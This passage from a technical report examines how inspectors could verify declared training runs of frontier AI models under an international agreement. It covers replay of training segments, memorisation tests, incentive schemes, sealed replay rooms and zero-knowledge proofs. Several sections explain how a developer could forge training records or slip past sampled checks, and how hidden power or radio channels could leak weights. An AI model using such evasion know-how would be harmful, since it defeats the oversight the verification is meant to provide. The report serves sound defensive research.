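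The trusted cluster makes such tests harder to keep secret. A developer will not let an unknown program read its weights, because the program might leak information through its results. The inspector could commit to a test by giving the developer its hash before the developer hands over its record, then reveal the test afterwards for the developer to examine. By then the developer could not change that record, but it could prepare for the same test next time, so inspectors would need a steady supply of new tests.

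*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines several earlier schemes, all with formal security guarantees, for certifying a model's properties without revealing the model. Most either trust the developer's data or model, or do not state when the developer first sees the audit data. A developer that sees the audit data before committing to its own data and model can forge training data that makes the model pass.

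### What exact matching adds

If a re-run must match the recorded weights exactly, a forger cannot hide false steps within a tolerance. Zhao and colleagues rely on exact matching to stop the attacks of 2021 and 2022. Their trainers use assigned random seeds, and re-running a stage must produce the same weights. They concede that different machines may round differently, so they propose high-precision arithmetic with a tolerance too small for any useful cheating. Choosing that tolerance brings back part of the calibration problem.

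Exact matching also makes stochastic spoofs harder, because a different dataset would almost never lead to exactly the same checkpoint by chance. In the trillion-parameter example, a segment uses 20 billion tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries about 17 bits, so the segment's data contains at most roughly $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ bits. The weights at the end of the segment contain $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ bits, about 100 times as many, so there are vastly more possible checkpoints than possible datasets. Fang and colleagues make a similar point about a small classifier, in which one image has 3,072 numbers but the gradient has 270,000.

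The calculation assumes that training results are scattered at random, which is only roughly true. Changing a few words of the training data may change some weights so little that rounding hides the difference. Over the whole run, the data contains about ten times as many bits as the final weights, so other valid runs that end at the same weights may well exist, but nobody has a practical way to find them. If the developer had committed to intermediate checkpoints during the run, even fewer false records would work, because each would have to match every checkpoint.

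### Testing whether a checkpoint learned the declared data

Choi and colleagues developed a test that is cheap enough to run on every segment. It relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measure memorisation as

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the example and $\bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}$ is the average loss on text kept out of training. The value should jump at the checkpoint that follows the example's segment and then slowly fall. If the developer invented a checkpoint, or trained on other data, the jump will be missing. The agreed random order also determines which text to hold out, so the developer cannot choose it to suit the test.

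The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The inspector finds the level of improvement that 10 per cent of held-out examples fall below. If the developer used the whole segment, far fewer than 10 per cent of the segment's examples should fall below that level. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them should fall below it. If 5 per cent of the segment's examples do, the developer skipped at most about half of the segment.

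The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. The table gives the results of the simulated attacks on GPT-2.

| Simulated cheating | Result |
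|---|---|
| Joining two runs | The weights jumped at the join, and the next checkpoint showed no memory of the data declared before it |
| Inventing the later checkpoints | The loss on held-out text could look normal, but the memorisation pattern was missing |
| Skipping 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment | The test distinguished these segments from honest ones |
| Adding 50 per cent more text from the same source | The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far |
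| Adding 5 per cent of computer code from another source | The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far |

Most of these tests needed only 1 per cent of the training data. Each sampled example requires four loss calculations, and each calculation takes about a third as much computing as training on the example, so the total is about 1.3 per cent of the computing used for training. That would take four months on the small trusted cluster in the running example. Choi and colleagues could sometimes see the effect with 0.1 per cent of the data, which would shorten the test to 12 days.

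Testing every segment helps where random replays are weakest, such as when a developer has invented a single join between two runs. The test has a good chance of identifying the segment with the join, which the inspector can then replay. However, the developer has to load every checkpoint onto the trusted cluster, as in a search for the largest changes.

Undeclared data is the main weakness. The inspector cannot test whether the model has memorized a text that the inspector does not know about, and the movement of the weights reveals only large additions. If the developer adds data throughout the run, all the segments show the same larger movement and none stands out, so the inspector still has to replay a few at random. A modest addition to a few segments escapes all these tests. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect backdoors or the use of particular copyrighted works.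 Liu and Sharma similarly object that proof that a model learned the declared data does not rule out that it also learned something else.

It is also uncertain how well the test would work on a frontier model. The effect was clearer in larger Pythia models, which is encouraging. Near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, it weakened in the smallest model but remained clear in the one with one billion parameters. All the models were language models, and the largest was a thousand times smaller than the one in the running example. Choi and colleagues did not test forgers who combined several kinds of cheating or who designed their records to pass the memorisation test.

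### Making forgery unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues aim for incentive security, a more modest goal than catching every forger. A scheme has incentive security if a trainer who wants to make money always earns most by working honestly. In their setting, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) pays trainers for completed work. The trainer posts a hash after each stage of the run, and a checker repeats a few random stages.

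Suppose the reward is $R$, honest training of the whole model costs $C$, and a trainer does a share $\rho$ of the work and invents the rest at no cost. The record passes with probability $Q$, and a trainer who fails pays a penalty of $\gamma R$. If no other trainer competes for the reward, the expected profit is

$$u(\rho) = Q R - (1-Q)\gamma R - \rho C$$

If a trainer actually performs a fraction $\rho$ of the run and invents the rest, the record passes one random check with probability $\rho$. Even without a penalty for failing, a single check is enough to make honest training the most profitable choice when the reward $R$ exceeds the full training cost $C$. Inventing part of the run reduces the expected reward and the training cost by the same proportion, so the expected profit is $\rho(R - C)$, which is highest when $\rho = 1$. If the reward is $120 and training costs $100, an honest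 trainer expects to earn $20, and one who invents half of the run expects to earn $10.

Competition makes cheating more tempting, since a trainer who skips work may finish first. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of checks needed under competition grows, but only logarithmically with the length of the run. If trainers put down a deposit about as large as the reward, a fixed number of checks is enough for a run of any length.

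This calculation does not fit states well. A state would forge a record to gain a forbidden capability and would hardly care about saving on computing costs. That capability may come from a single false segment. If one segment in 1,000 is false, one random check has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, so the penalty would have to be 999 times the gain to deter forgery. States also do not put down deposits, and a state that doubts its rivals would agree on sanctions may heavily discount any threatened penalty. The approach is sound in principle, since Shavit's covert adversary also weighs gains against the risk of exposure, but nobody can reliably estimate what a military advantage is worth to a government.

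Zhao and colleagues describe the verifier's dilemma, in which a checker whose checks deter all cheating never finds any, and so can save effort by reporting success without looking. They prove that no system of rewards can make both the trainer and the checker honest if checking takes effort and the checker reports only "success" or "fail". They propose that trainers plant harmless deviations in the record and that the checker earn a reward for finding them. A rival state has its own reasons to look carefully, but an international inspectorate might grow careless after years of clean results. Its member states could test it by submitting records of practice runs that include segments they know to be false.

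### Security proofs and the size of the models

No scheme yet has both a security proof that would hold against a hostile developer and a demonstration at frontier scale. Liu and Sharma come closest in one respect. They prove that an honest run always passes their check, and they prove an upper limit on the probability that a record with a given number of false updates passes. The proof covers a version in which a cryptographic method guarantees that the recording program ran correctly. The faster version they tested at large scale relies on an obfuscated program instead, so the proof does not cover it.

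The paper's fingerprint of the weights addresses a problem with ordinary tolerances, which can miss a change confined to a few weights. It combines the weights in each layer into a smaller set of numbers, which such a change would almost certainly alter. To keep the fingerprint the same, a forger would have to change many weights at once, which an occasional replay is more likely to detect.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, could offer a stronger guarantee. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), such proofs for training are prototypes, and training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model. Even a perfect proof would show only that training on the committed data produces the committed weights.

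An inspector of a frontier run would therefore have to rely largely on the fact that known attacks fail, and few researchers have tried to forge a record from the developer's position. They could start with Open-1B, whose complete record is published, so any team can work from it as a developer could. They could try to produce a second record that uses substantially different data and still passes an agreed set of tests, then report the resources they needed.

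## Where the replay runs and who sees the weights

The computer that replays a segment has to hold the developer's model, training data and code in readable form. The developer wants to control that computer, because anyone else who controls it could copy the model. But if the developer controls it, the inspector has little reason to believe the result.

### What the replay machine has to hold

A training step multiplies the weights by numbers calculated from the training text, so the machine needs the weights themselves and cannot compute a gradient from a hash. For each segment, the developer has to load the full starting checkpoint, the segment's training data, and the code with its settings. In the running example of a trillion-parameter model, the checkpoint is 12 terabytes, the text is 80 gigabytes, and the code may be only a few megabytes.

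The developer has to load the checkpoint at the end of the segment only if the two sides allow a tolerance. The machine then has to subtract one set of weights from the other, because hashes cannot show how close two files are. If the two sides require an exact match, the machine can hash the weights it has calculated and compare the hash with the developer's commitment. With 29 replays, exact matching halves what the developer has to load, from about 700 terabytes to 350.

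This saves storage and transfer time but hides little, because the replay produces the weights at the end of the segment. Hashes limit who sees the weights, but a machine still has to load them.

Replaying fewer segments would not protect the weights much. A checkpoint from the last weeks of training is an almost finished model, so a single late segment exposes most of what a thief would want. Excluding late segments from the random selection would tell the developer where it could cheat without being caught. Each replay also needs the complete training code, so even one exposes all of it. Fewer replays would reduce only how much training data is exposed.

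### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who has readable weights | What leaves the room | Whom each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector receives a copy | Developer and inspector | Checkpoints, data and code | The developer must trust the inspector not to keep or use the files; the inspector relies on its own machines |
| One isolated cluster | Developer, and the cluster during the replay | "Passed" or "failed" | Both must trust the same chips and the people who guard them |
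| Separate machines that must agree | Developer, and several small clusters with different owners in a sealed room | A verdict on which the machines agree | Each must trust its own machine, some simple optical parts that both inspect, and the guards |
| Secure chip enclaves | Developer, and a protected part of the chip | A verdict signed by the chip | Both must trust the chip's maker and its defences against physical attack |
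| The developer's own machines | Developer only | Hashes and the result the developer reports | The inspector must trust the developer or check the result in another way |

Giving the inspector a copy of the weights would be the easiest arrangement to organise. It would also be the hardest for a developer to accept, because the inspector could use the model, train it further or pass it to companies in the inspector's own country, and the developer could never get it back. This arrangement suits models like Open-1B, whose weights are already public.

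### One cluster that both sides trust

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world and no storage that keeps data after the replay. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. Shavit suggests building one for each type of training chip to avoid compatibility problems.

Outside auditors could also use such a cluster to test a company's model without obtaining the weights. Shavit compares this with the secure centres where the US Census Bureau gives researchers access to confidential data. Researchers there can work with the data without taking it home, but the centres do not have to withstand a hostile intelligence service.

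Under a treaty, both sides would have to trust the same chips. The developer needs to know that the chips will not leak the model, and the inspector needs to know that they will not report a false match. At least one side will probably suspect the company that designed and made the chips, or that company's government. Inspecting the chips cannot fully remove that suspicion. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors during manufacture. This added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

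Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. Radiation measurements can help confirm that an object is a warhead, but they may also reveal its design. Researchers therefore developed information barriers, which analyse the measurements inside a closed system and show the inspector only the conclusion. One of them, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can examine, and gives a yes or no answer. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

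According to Cankaya, three decades of this research have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. He also quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. CIVET and TRIS are good precedents for releasing only a verdict, but they analyse one radiation measurement, while a replay needs hundreds of AI chips. Given this record, rival states seem unlikely to trust the same training cluster soon.

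### Enclaves and the developer's own machines

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a chip, with memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The chip also uses a secret key to sign a statement of which program is running in the enclave. Nvidia offers this on its AI chips as Confidential Computing. For a replay, the developer would encrypt its files so that only the enclave could open them. The enclave would run a program that both sides had approved, then sign the verdict.

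Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections. A developer that houses the chips could extract the signing key and forge verdicts, and an inspector that houses them could try to read the weights. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

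Cankaya's main objection is that enclaves rely on the manufacturer. He doubts that rival states would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Baker and colleagues think security features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges and expect that states may have to replace insecure chips. For now, an enclave makes more sense as extra protection inside a guarded room than as a replacement for one.

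The developer could avoid all this by replaying the segment on its own machines and sending the inspector a hash of the result. That hash alone proves almost nothing, because the developer already knows which hash the inspector expects.

Shavit suggests a stronger version, in which the inspector asks for extra material that the developer could supply only if the original transcript were authentic. One example is a series of checkpoints within a segment, each with a lower loss than the last. The developer would recompute them in its own data centre. A neutral cluster would still have to confirm some of this material, but it might not need to be capable of large-scale training, which would make it much easier to maintain.

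In the running example, the developer could recompute the state after each of the segment's 100 steps, and the neutral cluster could repeat one step in 2.2 hours instead of spending nine days on the whole segment. But if only one step was false, the cluster would have a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. The cluster would also need the full weights and optimizer state for the step it repeated, so this method exposes as much of the model as a full replay does.

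### Separate machines that must agree

Cankaya's 2026 design does not need a shared chip. He developed it mainly to check how developers use finished models, but it can also replay training steps. At least three small clusters stand in a sealed room at the developer's site. The developer, the inspector and a third party each trust a different cluster. The clusters use hardware from different suppliers and share as little software as possible. A check has five steps.

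1. The inspector sends a challenge, which consists of the hashes of the records it wants to check. The challenge travels over a one-way optical link, with only a laser at the inspector's end and only a light sensor at the other. The developer monitors the link for any signal going the wrong way.
2. The developer opens the records by loading the files behind those hashes, along with the hardware and software details needed to repeat the calculation. Optical splitters, which are simply glass fibres fused together, divide the incoming light so that every cluster receives the same input.
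3. Each cluster checks the files against the hashes and replays the calculation independently. It then tests whether the work complied with the agreement.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the two sides investigate.
5. An agreed verdict leaves through a gateway that the developer controls. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message that the inspector's machine has hidden in the light itself. It also sends verdicts in batches or at random times, because their timing could carry a message too. A splitter returns a copy to the inspector's machine, which can confirm that the gateway has not altered the verdict.

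If the clusters find nothing wrong, the outgoing message can contain only the hashes the inspector asked about. If they find a violation, the message can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The two sides still have to rely on some shared parts, such as splitters, but these contain no computer logic. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove one at short notice and take it apart in a laboratory.

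The clusters need fast AI chips, which are so complex that even their owner cannot fully vet them. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a small, simple computer, the instructor, and a fast replay machine, the executor. The instructor sends the executor the inputs but not the result that the developer declared, and then compares the two results itself. Because the executor never receives the declared result, it cannot return that result without doing the calculation, even if someone has tampered with it.

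In a training replay, the instructor also has to pay attention to the order in which the executor runs the segments. If the inspector draws two neighbouring segments, the executor has to finish the earlier one before it receives the starting checkpoint of the later one, because that checkpoint is the result the earlier replay is supposed to reproduce.

Withholding the expected result from the executor might not be enough if the developer had tampered with the executor's chips. The developer supplies the training data and could hide in it the forbidden examples it had actually used. A tampered chip could extract those examples, train on them and produce the declared weights. This attack would take great skill, but it is one reason for the three clusters to use chips from different suppliers.

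An exact replay is harder on chips from different suppliers, because emulating the developer's chips in software is still far too slow for whole segments. If all three clusters used the developer's type of chip, they could share a flaw. A different party would still instruct each cluster, which would limit the damage.

By Cankaya's standard, a party can trust a chip only if it manufactured and assembled the chip at home. Few countries could build a cluster that met this standard, and a state with no advanced chip industry would have to rely on an ally's cluster.

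The design also needs three times as much hardware as a single trusted cluster. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations per second, a cluster one hundredth as fast as the developer's would need about 390 chips, and three clusters would need nearly 1,200, or 3 per cent of the developer's hardware. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping the cost of verification below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. One sealed room could serve several training runs, which would reduce the share for each.

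Any party can block a verdict by making its own cluster disagree. A developer who knew that a replay was about to expose a false segment could do this and blame a technical fault. Any agreement has to tolerate some genuine faults. If it excused one per 29 replays, the developer could pass off its first failed replay as a fault, so the inspector would have to hit two false segments. When a tenth of the run is false, 29 replays have about an 80 per cent chance of hitting at least two false segments, compared with 95 per cent for at least one. The inspector could prevent this by insisting on repeating the same segment until the clusters agree, but each repeat would take nine days.

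### How much could leak

The verdicts themselves reveal little, but the inspector's machine could leak information by deliberately reporting a wrong result. No verdict would then appear, and the inspector outside would learn something from its absence. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes an agreed limit, but the pattern of faults can carry more than one bit per fault. Up to two faults in 29 replays can form 436 patterns, enough to answer eight yes-or-no questions about the developer's secrets, such as whether it uses a particular training method.

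Signals that bypass the gateway could carry far more data. A malicious program could alternate between heavy and light work so that the cluster's power consumption encoded a message, which an accomplice could read from the power line. Radio emissions could carry messages in the same way. Cankaya considers these the fastest hidden channels and suggests countering them with power filters, shielded enclosures and deliberate noise. For the developer's main data centre, he thinks keeping hidden signals below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

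Suppose that one kilobit per second escapes from the sealed room. A trillion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, contain $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so they would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{3}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 250\ \text{years}$$

to leave the room. Smaller secrets would escape much sooner.

| Secret | Size | Time at one kilobit per second |
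|---|---|---|
| A trillion 8-bit weights | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| Training text for one segment | 80 gigabytes | 20 years |
| A file of training code | 1 megabyte | 2.2 hours |
| A private document or conversation | 10 kilobytes | 80 seconds |
| A sentence describing a new training method | 200 bytes | Under 2 seconds |

The size of the weights protects them. Even if a thief could compress them to a tenth of their size, sending them out would take 25 years, and the model would be out of date long before then. Code and the most valuable information about the data are too small to be protected this way. A thief could send out a short list of the data sources and their proportions within seconds. A malicious program would also send whatever is most valuable first.

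Slowing the leak a thousandfold, to one bit per second, would still let the one-megabyte code file out in about three months. The 29 replays in the running example take nine months on the small cluster, so the guards would have to limit the leak to about one bit every three seconds to keep the file from getting out in that time. Cankaya sets a similarly strict standard for the sealed room, where he thinks even a few bits could matter.

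Methods and data may therefore be harder to protect than weights. A developer could put fewer secrets into the replay by using published training code wherever possible, but its newest methods would still be exposed.

### Whether a dispute exposes only one operation

If a replay fails, the Verde procedure can narrow the disagreement to a single operation, and a referee can settle it by recalculating that operation. The referee needs only the operation's inputs. For a matrix multiplication in a trillion-parameter model, those inputs might be a block of 16,000 by 16,000 weights (less than 0.03 per cent of the model) and some intermediate numbers calculated from part of a batch.

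To reach that point, however, the procedure compares two complete sets of hashes, one from the developer and one from a second party that has already run the same segment with all the weights, data and code. The narrowing therefore limits only what the referee sees.

The procedure could still improve Cankaya's design if the developer's and the inspector's clusters both replayed the segment and the third party needed only a small machine to settle disagreements. This would cut the hardware by a third and leave one fewer cluster with the full weights. But a developer who had secretly taken control of the inspector's cluster could make the two results agree, and the third party would never be asked to check them.

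The developer could be the only party to run the whole segment if it committed to the inputs and outputs of every operation. A trusted machine would then recalculate a few operations chosen at random, so no outside machine would hold all the weights at once. But a forger could falsify a single operation, such as the one that reads the training text. If a step contained 10,000 operations, checking one at random would find the false one only one time in 10,000. The recalculated outputs would also have to match the committed ones exactly, and the method would need a very large number of hashes.

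### Would rival states accept such a room?

A sealed room is much easier to protect than a data centre. Cankaya thinks the one in his design could be as small as three server racks, though training replays on the scale of the running example would need more. The machines serve no customers, so they can run slowly and without an internet connection. Guards from both sides can watch everyone who enters. If an inspector's state tried to steal the model, it would also risk being exposed and causing the agreement to collapse. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access to data centres can often make up for technology that is not ready.

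The history of nuclear arms control offers some support too. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. States accepted considerable risks to get these systems. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and states allowed inspectors and equipment near sensitive information. The strongest systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

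The opposing case is that a state would risk more with a sealed room than it did with those inspections. American and Soviet inspectors mostly made simple measurements, and knowing where a missile is does not let anyone build one. Here the developer would load its best model onto a rival's computer. A theft could not be undone, and the developer might never discover it. Cankaya points out that an attacker could build a replica of the room, practise in secret, and act only once the attack worked reliably. He has not settled how to install the machines securely, supply them with power, or feed in the data without creating a new route for leaks.

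The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that rivals will tolerate inspectors than that they will tolerate each other's computers. A state is unlikely to accept the room for its newest model until hostile teams have tried and failed to extract secrets from a working version of the room. The two sides could begin with older models, whose methods competitors already know. They could also agree to replay a new run only after a year or two, since the developer's early commitments would prevent it from changing the record. The delay would make a leak less harmful, but the inspector would learn of a violation long after the developer had begun to use the model.

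## Proving a segment without showing the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, no machine outside the developer's control would have to hold the weights. The developer would do all the computing itself and send the inspector the proof, a short file that the inspector could check on an ordinary computer. Researchers have produced such proofs of training only for small models and for fine-tuning that changes a small part of a large one.

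### What the proof would establish

For one training step, the developer would prove this statement:

> I know weights, optimizer state and training data that match these hashes, and one update of this kind turns the first checkpoint into the second.

With $r$ for the secret random values in the commitments, and the other symbols as before, the statement becomes three equations:

$$H(r_i, \theta_i, s_i) = h_i, \qquad H(r_d, d_i) = h_d, \qquad H(r_{i+1}, f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)) = h_{i+1}$$

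The inspector already holds the three hashes on the right. The weights, optimizer state, data and random values stay hidden, as do the gradients and all other intermediate numbers. The inspector usually knows the function $f$, which includes the architecture (the number, type and size of the model's layers), the training algorithm and its settings. To cover a segment, the developer proves each step in turn, using the final hash of one step as the starting hash of the next.

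*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that such a proof needs. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The inspector learns nothing except that the statement is true. The size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation.

### From a training step to equations

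Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. Their designers therefore have to rewrite a training step as equations between whole numbers. Take a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2.0 and a learning rate of 0.01. Counted in thousandths, the weight is 500 and the learning rate is 10, so the update is

$$w' = w - 10g, \qquad 480 = 500 - 10 \times 2$$

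The developer proves that it knows secret values of $w$, $w'$ and $g$ that satisfy this equation and all the equations that link $g$ to the data and the other weights. Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as equations. For these, a table lists every valid pair of input and output, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

A verifier can ask random questions instead of checking every equation separately. Suppose $C$ should be the product of matrices $A$ and $B$. Freivalds' algorithm picks a random column of numbers $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. For matrices with 16,000 rows and columns, this takes about 5,000 times fewer multiplications than recalculating the product. Most proof systems for large models use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of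 a billion terms in 30 short rounds of questions. The developer must commit to its numbers before seeing the questions, so it cannot adjust them to fit.

A proof is therefore fast to check but slow to produce, because the developer has to recalculate every intermediate number in the new arithmetic and commit to it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion parameters takes 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

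Training is harder to prove than inference. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, which calculates the model's output, requires two more in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Adam then needs a division and a square root for every weight. The weights also change at every step, so each step needs a new commitment, whereas a developer proving inference can commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment for every answer. In tests by Liang and colleagues, computing a commitment suited to their proof system took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on one A100 chip. At that rate, committing to a trillion parameters would take 34 to 39 hours on one chip after every step.

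Rounding is another obstacle, because Freivalds' algorithm adds numbers in a different order from the original calculation and would reject honest floating-point results. Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers. The converted model gives nearly the same answers in inference, but in training even a tiny difference changes the checkpoint's hash, so a proof about the converted calculation would not match the developer's record.

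### Measured costs

Garg, Goel and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, and applied it to logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues used a system called Kaizen to prove full training steps of a deep network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* credits Kaizen with a better way to combine the proofs of many steps. ZKAudit, also from 2024, proved training steps of a smaller image classifier.

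The largest results since then are for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added beside them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves LoRA training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster proofs but gives no model size. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Liang and colleagues. Its figures for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models come from new measurements by Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA.

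| What the developer proves | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of a logistic regression (2023) | 1,000 | Not stated | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment | 30 seconds | 350 megabytes |
| One step of an image classifier, Kaizen (2024) | 10.1 million | Not stated | 15 minutes, plus 4 for the commitment | 0.13 seconds | 1.6 megabytes |
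| One step of an image classifier, ZKAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | Not stated | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 seconds | 9 kilobytes |
| One LoRA step (2025) | Not stated | Two to four 80-gigabyte chips | 17 to 31 seconds | 0.008 seconds | 220 kilobytes |
| One LoRA step (2026 measurement) | 7 billion | One A100 | 4.2 minutes | 40 seconds | Not stated |
| One LoRA step (2026 measurement) | 13 billion | One A100 | 5.5 minutes | 47 seconds | Not stated |

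Kaizen proved updates to all the weights of a model with 10.1 million parameters, the largest in the table for such a proof. The trillion-parameter model in the running example is about 100,000 times as large. We can infer little about that gap from the LoRA results, because LoRA keeps nearly all the weights fixed. Even with so few weights changing, proving a LoRA step of the 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running the step, and the ratio rose with the length of the text.

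Proofs of inference are further along than proofs of training, but they don't cover gradients or weight updates. zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes on an A100, with a proof under 200 kilobytes. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that zkGPT took less than 25 seconds for the much smaller GPT-2 and produced a 101-kilobyte proof. One company claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, in a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

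zkLLMPoT proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a stated loss on texts that the auditor chooses after the commitment. Despite its title, it does not cover the training process. Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, which they got by adding up separate measurements of the parts. Such a proof could replace part of the replay system. For example, the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues needs only losses, so a developer could prove them for each checkpoint without loading the checkpoints onto a trusted cluster. But the auditor sees the texts, so the method would suit only training data that the developer is willing to show.

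### Proving a random sample

Suppose that proving a calculation takes a million times as much computing as the calculation itself, and that the developer sets aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power for proofs. It can then prove one part in a billion of its work:

$$\frac{0.001}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-9}$$

If proving a computation takes about a million times as much compute as running it, 0.1 per cent of the compute used in a 100,000-step run would be enough to prove one ten-thousandth of a step. A step takes 78 seconds on the original cluster, so proving one would occupy the entire cluster for two and a half years. At VeriLoRA's highest measured ratio, 11,100, the proof would take ten days on the entire cluster, or 27 years on 0.1 per cent of it.

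The developer therefore has to divide each step into much smaller pieces and commit to the inputs and outputs of each. One piece might multiply a block of 16,000 by 16,000 weights with the numbers for 2,048 tokens, which takes about $10^{12}$ operations. The whole run takes $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so one part in a billion of it is about 114,000 pieces. If every piece of a single step were false, drawing that many pieces at random would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Replaying 29 whole segments would have only a 2.9 per cent chance of finding a single false segment.

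A careful forger would falsify far less than a whole step. It could calculate the gradients correctly and then replace the weights during the update, which takes perhaps ten operations per weight, or less than a hundred-millionth of the step's computing work. Random samples weighted by computing work would almost never include the update, so the inspector should sample each kind of operation separately. If the proving overhead were the same for every kind, the budget could cover the complete weight update in 12,000 of the 100,000 steps. But the forger could tamper with another small operation, such as the addition of gradients from different chips, so the inspector would have to divide the budget among all the small operations.

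### The 2026 proposal for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a system based on sampled proofs.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a full description of the training step, including the architecture.
2. At every step, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate numbers per layer. A device that the inspector installs on the network cables hashes the traffic between machines. This gives the inspector a record that does not come from the developer.
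3. Once the hashes are fixed, the inspector picks a step and random positions within it.
4. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and gives the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program compares the results with the earlier hashes and recalculates only the entries at the chosen positions.

The recalculation copies the chip's own rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. The inspector samples 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most $10^{-20}$.

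The system can also enforce a rule during the run. If the rule limits total computation, each proof adds the operations of its step to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit. If the rule restricts the training data, the developer would prove what share of a random sample of that data a public classifier flags as forbidden.

Most of this exists only on paper.

| Part | State in June 2026 | Figure |
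|---|---|---|
| Training that repeats bit for bit | Measured with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips | 1.6 to 8.2 per cent slower |
| Repeatable sums when chips share the work within a layer | Measured for existing methods; a faster replacement is only a proposal | 64 to 89 per cent less bandwidth |
| Hashing during training | Estimate for a future, optimised program | 0.5 to 1.5 per cent slower |
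| Network device for the fastest links | Specified | None |
| Proof of a complete step of a 405-billion-parameter model | Estimate | 7 hours on 1,024 chips; about 200 kilobytes |
| All sampled proofs for a $100 million run | Estimate | $326,000 |

The first measurement also matters for ordinary replay, since it found that exact matching caused a far smaller slowdown than the fivefold one of Open-1B. However, it was made on a single machine and did not require different types of chip to produce identical results. The estimate for hashing looks optimistic, because Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the numbers passing between blocks of layers and slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent.

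The estimate for a "complete step" covers only 2,048 tokens. A step in the running example has 200 million tokens, so a proof of that size would cover about 1/98,000 of it.

Sampling can also miss small changes. A matrix product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns has 33.5 million entries. If the developer falsified 1,000 of them, 4,605 random checks would have only a 13 per cent chance of finding any. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a single false step would probably go undetected too, as it would with sampled replays. The design protects secrets better than replay does, but it still checks only a sample of the work.

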